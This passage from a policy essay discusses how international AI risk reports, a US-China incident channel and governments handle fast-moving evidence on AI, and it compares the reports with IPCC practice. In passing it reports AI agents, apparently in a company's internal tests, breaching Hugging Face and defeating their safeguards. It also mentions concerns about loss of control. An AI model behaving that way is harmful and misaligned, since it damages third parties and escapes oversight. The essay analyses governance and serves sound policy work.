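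Most states cannot do this. Developers in the United States and China made almost 89% of the notable models of 2024, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* quotes the UN panel's warning that most countries depend on systems "they can't build, audit, or fully control". For these countries, a published report may be the best evidence available, while a state that hosts developers can compare the same report with what its own officials have seen.

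Host governments still know less than outsiders might suppose. Lee and Hedlin point out in their opinion article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September sets no reporting deadline. The federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. If the centre spent its whole budget testing the 59 notable models that American developers released in 2025, it would have about $250,000 for each.

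China's government has wider powers over its companies, and its internet regulator recently began requiring safety tests and protection against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin write that China has no central body specialising in AI safety, and that several ministries and agencies share the work. A government with the right to see a model may still lack anyone who can test it properly.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

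The United States and China have started to build a more direct route. After Xi's state visit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

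The two governments' announcements show why shared definitions matter. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council referring to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but researchers normally use the term for something far beyond today's systems. VOA reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, used it in November for a system 1,000 times smarter than people. A negotiator who read the American text in that sense could conclude that it doesn't cover an ordinary AI agent breaking into a hospital.

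A warning through the channel could arrive within hours, whereas the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach took ten weeks. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and Lee and Hedlin argue that the companies do not currently supply the information the channel would need. OpenAI did not announce that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until eight days after it ended, so even a perfect channel might have carried no warning for a week.

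Each side also has reasons to withhold information, because describing an incident can reveal what a model can do. A government receives only what its rival decides to share through the channel, with no independent check. The channel is therefore more useful in emergencies than for judging how advanced the other side's models are. Other countries learn nothing from it unless the two governments publish a summary.

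### Acting on incomplete evidence

After officials judge how reliable a finding is, they still have to decide whether it is enough to act on. The UN panel leans towards precaution. Its members warned in July that evidence may become clear only when it is too late to use, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Guterres went further at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

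One objection is that no science can guarantee the absence of catastrophe, so this standard would justify precaution forever. The 2026 safety report partly answers this by noting that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable reliability limits, and that computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances for AI. On that reading, the standard requires a measured level of risk, which developers could in principle meet. A harder problem is that precaution does not determine what a government should do. One country might respond to the panel's warning by restricting AI agents, another by giving them quickly to the people who defend its networks.

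According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio and the other panel members try to distinguish between evidence from the breach and plausible future developments in their September brief. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

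The distinction is sound but easy to lose in a short text. The same press release states that the agents' safeguards failed, which investigators established. It adds that today's safeguards may not work against agents that can plan around them, which is an extrapolation. It then concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a judgement that rests on both. Common Dreams put part of that phrase in its headline. An official who briefs a minister should label each sentence as a finding, an extrapolation or a judgement before passing it on.

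In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to making strong evidence a condition for regulation. They compare such demands to how tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay rules by calling for more research. AI companies also control much of the access researchers need, so evidence may be missing because researchers lacked that access. Casper et al. want governments to begin with laws that produce evidence, such as laws that require model registration and independent risk assessments, and laws that protect whistleblowers.

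The breaches of 2026 support their point about access, because the evidence was in the companies' own records for weeks or months. But the duty to report that they favor can fill government offices with documents that officials lack the staff to read or that the law bars officials from sharing. It also does not settle how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to evidence-based policy but reaches similar proposals. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, require more openness about safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Monitoring after release would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in its own tests. The proposals would need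 to cover internal use to solve publication lag. Casper and Bommasani both belong to the writing group of the 2026 safety report, so the two groups are not opposing camps.

A government that acts on the first impressive result may regulate a problem that never arises, and real examples support the case for waiting. Training-compute limits became less useful within a few years. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions on AI tools for finding software flaws could hold back defenders, who use the same methods as attackers. Technical advances may also take a long time to matter outside the laboratory. For example, medical AI that matches doctors in research often needs another three to five years before hospitals use it widely.

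Waiting has a downside that these examples don't show, because some decisions by developers are irreversible. Once a company has released a model that anyone can download, nobody can recall it. A poorly chosen compute limit is more a reason to write rules that regulators can revise than a reason to have no rules.

A government should therefore ask for stronger evidence when a measure would be harder to undo. Incident reporting is fairly cheap and can be abolished later, so a plausible risk is enough to justify it. A long ban on a type of model needs much better evidence, because it could do lasting damage if the risk turned out to be small. A pause of a few weeks while testers examine one model falls in between.

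### How climate assessment compares

The UN panel aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate change, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC accepted papers up to 31 January and published on 9 August, a gap of just over six months, compared with two months for the 2026 safety report.

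The delay does little harm in climate science because the climate changes slowly. Human activity has been warming the planet by about 0.2 °C a decade, or 0.01 °C in six months. The length of the tasks that AI can complete may grow by 40% during the safety report's two-month delay, so copying the IPCC's timetable would make the AI reports worse.

The IPCC also publishes special reports on single subjects, which resemble the UN panel's thematic briefs but take much longer. Governments asked for one on 1.5 °C of warming in December 2015. The authors stopped accepting new papers in May 2018 and published the report that October, almost three years after the request. Governments had a reason to use the report because they had requested it and knew it was coming. They also approved its summary line by line, a power that neither AI body gives them. Skipping this approval saves time and protects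 the authors from political pressure, but a government can more easily ignore a text it never approved.

Two IPCC practices would work well in AI risk assessments. The IPCC announces its literature deadlines in advance, so researchers know when to finish a paper and readers know which papers a report's authors could have seen. It also defines its probability terms, so "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. An official who reads in an AI report that something is "plausible" has no such scale for interpreting the word.

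### Redesigning the reports

Both AI bodies recognise that their texts need revision. Bengio and colleagues call existing reviews, including their own, "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes in its July report that any snapshot "requires a commitment to revision", and the United Nations promises regular assessments as AI evolves.

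Rolling updates are the most practical remedy, provided they cover only what ages quickly. A small team could revise the capability scores and the statements about what AI cannot yet do every few months, and leave the chapters on causes for the annual edition. Outside experts would then have only a few pages to review. Each version would need a number and a date, since two governments could otherwise quote different figures from the same report. Each fast-ageing statement could also carry a date after which readers should check it again.

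Confidential briefings would give the UN panel evidence about companies' internal models. Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX. But governments could not check a finding that rests on a private conversation, and companies would be reluctant to share secrets with a panel whose members come from rival countries. It might work better for the panel to ask each company, before publication, whether any unpublished result makes a particular sentence false. The company would answer only yes or no, and after a "yes" the panel could soften or remove the sentence. Even a "yes" would reveal something, and a company could answer dishonestly, so this would catch some errors but not replace independent tests.

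Forecasts with stated ranges would help people who read a report well after its publication. The 2026 edition says that AI completes half-hour software tasks 80% of the time. It could have added that, with a doubling time of four to seven months, the task length would probably be between two and eight hours by December 2026. The range is wide, but a reader in December would know not to plan around half an hour.

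Forecasters can be wrong as a group, as they were about FrontierMath. The 2026 edition also cites a pilot study on the chance that six years' worth of AI progress happens in two. The median AI forecasting expert put it at 20%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record) put it at 8%. Estimates rose to 18% under the assumption that AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. Publishing both groups' numbers shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked, which a single average would hide.

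Another proposal divides the work between two bodies. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set it out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They suggested a broad UN-led assessment with wide political support, alongside a narrower independent report on the risks of advanced AI. A panel of forty members from all regions can represent more of the world, while a small technical team can work faster.

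Governments now have roughly this arrangement, but in 2026 the UN panel published more often than the smaller technical team. The division of labour could still work if the governments behind the safety report asked the technical team for two capability updates a year, on dates fixed in advance. The UN panel could then cite those updates and spend its time on subjects where agreement among many countries matters more than speed.
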